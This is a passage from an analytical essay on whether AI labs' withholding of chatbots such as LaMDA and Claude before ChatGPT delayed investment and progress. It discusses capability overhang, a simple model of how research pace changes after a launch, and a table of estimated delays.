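
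The argument that the public would have rejected an earlier release is much stronger for LaMDA in 2021 than for Claude in mid-2022. Claude was built with methods much like ChatGPT's, only a few months earlier, so there is little reason to think the public would have been much less receptive to it in September than in December.

### The case that withholding made the shock larger

The opposing argument concerns capability overhang, which is ability that exists in built models but has not yet reached users. OpenAI has relied on similar reasoning to defend frequent releases. It holds that people adapt better to a series of small changes than to one large one, and that a lab learns from each release how to make the next one safer. Applied to the years before ChatGPT, the argument runs like this:

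1. Labs keep improving their models while they withhold them.
2. Sooner or later a competitor's launch or some other event forces the models out.
3. The longer the wait, the more the public's tools improve all at once.
4. A larger jump causes a more hurried reaction from companies, investors and governments.

Events after ChatGPT's launch support much of this. Within four months, the public had access to ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. Google and Anthropic could respond quickly because they already had chatbots. If they had started from nothing, ChatGPT would have had the market to itself for longer, and the winter of 2022 to 2023 would have been calmer.

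Clark made a related complaint before he and his colleagues at Anthropic had released anything. Willison quotes him in *4 items tagged “jackclark”* describing a future that had arrived but was "locked up in a datacenter", where small groups experimented with it and were afraid to use their power. In March 2023 he used "capability overhang" in a different sense, to mean abilities of GPT-4 that neither OpenAI nor its partners had discovered yet. Withholding a model may increase that kind of overhang, because a few hundred testers will find fewer of these abilities than a million users.

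OpenAI's history is the main problem for the argument. The company had been widening access to its language models since June 2020, yet ChatGPT still came as a shock, apparently because it was conversational and free to use on the web. Gradual release to developers had not prepared the public, and it is unclear whether gradual release of chatbots would have produced several small reactions or one large one sooner.

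The argument also tends to assume a fixed pace of research. If releases bring in money that speeds up research, releasing early makes each jump smaller but makes later jumps come sooner.

Both arguments can be right. Suppose models improve by 10 points a year before a successful launch and 15 points a year afterwards. If the launch comes a year late, the public gets 10 points of improvement in a single day, which is a larger shock. But from then on the best models are 5 points behind where they would have been, which is four months' progress at the faster pace. In general, if the pace is g before the launch and h afterwards, delaying the launch by d months sets the leading models back by d × (1 − g/h) months. If the money doesn't affect the pace, g equals h and the setback is zero.

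People who fear powerful AI itself may accept a larger shock to gain those four months, while those who care more about whether schools, courts and employers can adapt may prefer the earlier launch.

### How long the delays were

The following ranges are judgements, because nobody can observe how 2019 to 2022 would have gone if labs had released everything as soon as it was finished. There is also no good comparison group, since the organisations that published most freely were usually copying models that others had withheld. The last two ranges are much less certain than the others.

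| Outcome | Probable delay | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | 3 to 18 months for using a comparable model, and about 2 years for downloading one like GPT-3 | Claude was ready about 3 months before ChatGPT, Google announced LaMDA 18 months before it, and GPT-3's waiting list lasted 17 months |
| Replication | 2 weeks to 3 months where the lab published a paper, and perhaps 6 months more where it published nothing | Cottier's estimates for missing code and data, and for the time rivals would have needed to discover what GPT-3 showed |
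| Money and competitors | 3 to 9 months, though anything from none to 18 is possible | The dates at which Claude, GPT-3.5 and LaMDA could have been launched |
| Progress at the leading labs | None to 3 months | The continued training of larger models, and the steady growth in computing |

Withholding may have delayed the flow of money into AI by about three months, since Anthropic could have launched Claude that much earlier than ChatGPT. Amodei similarly estimated that the delay gained the world a few months. OpenAI finished training the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022 and might have turned it into a chatbot by the spring if it had foreseen the demand, in which case the delay was about nine months. It could have been eighteen months if LaMDA was good enough to succeed when Google announced it. It could also have been zero if an earlier launch would have flopped.

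How far withholding set back the leading labs depends on how long it delayed investment and how much that investment sped up research. If investment sped up research by 50%, a delay of three to nine months would have set the best models back by one to three months. If investment made no difference before 2023, the delay didn't set them back at all. A much larger estimate, nine months, requires assuming both that LaMDA would have set off the race in May 2021 and that the race doubled the pace of research. Delays in publishing the GPT-3 and Gopher papers may also have slowed rival labs somewhat, but those labs were already training large models of their own.
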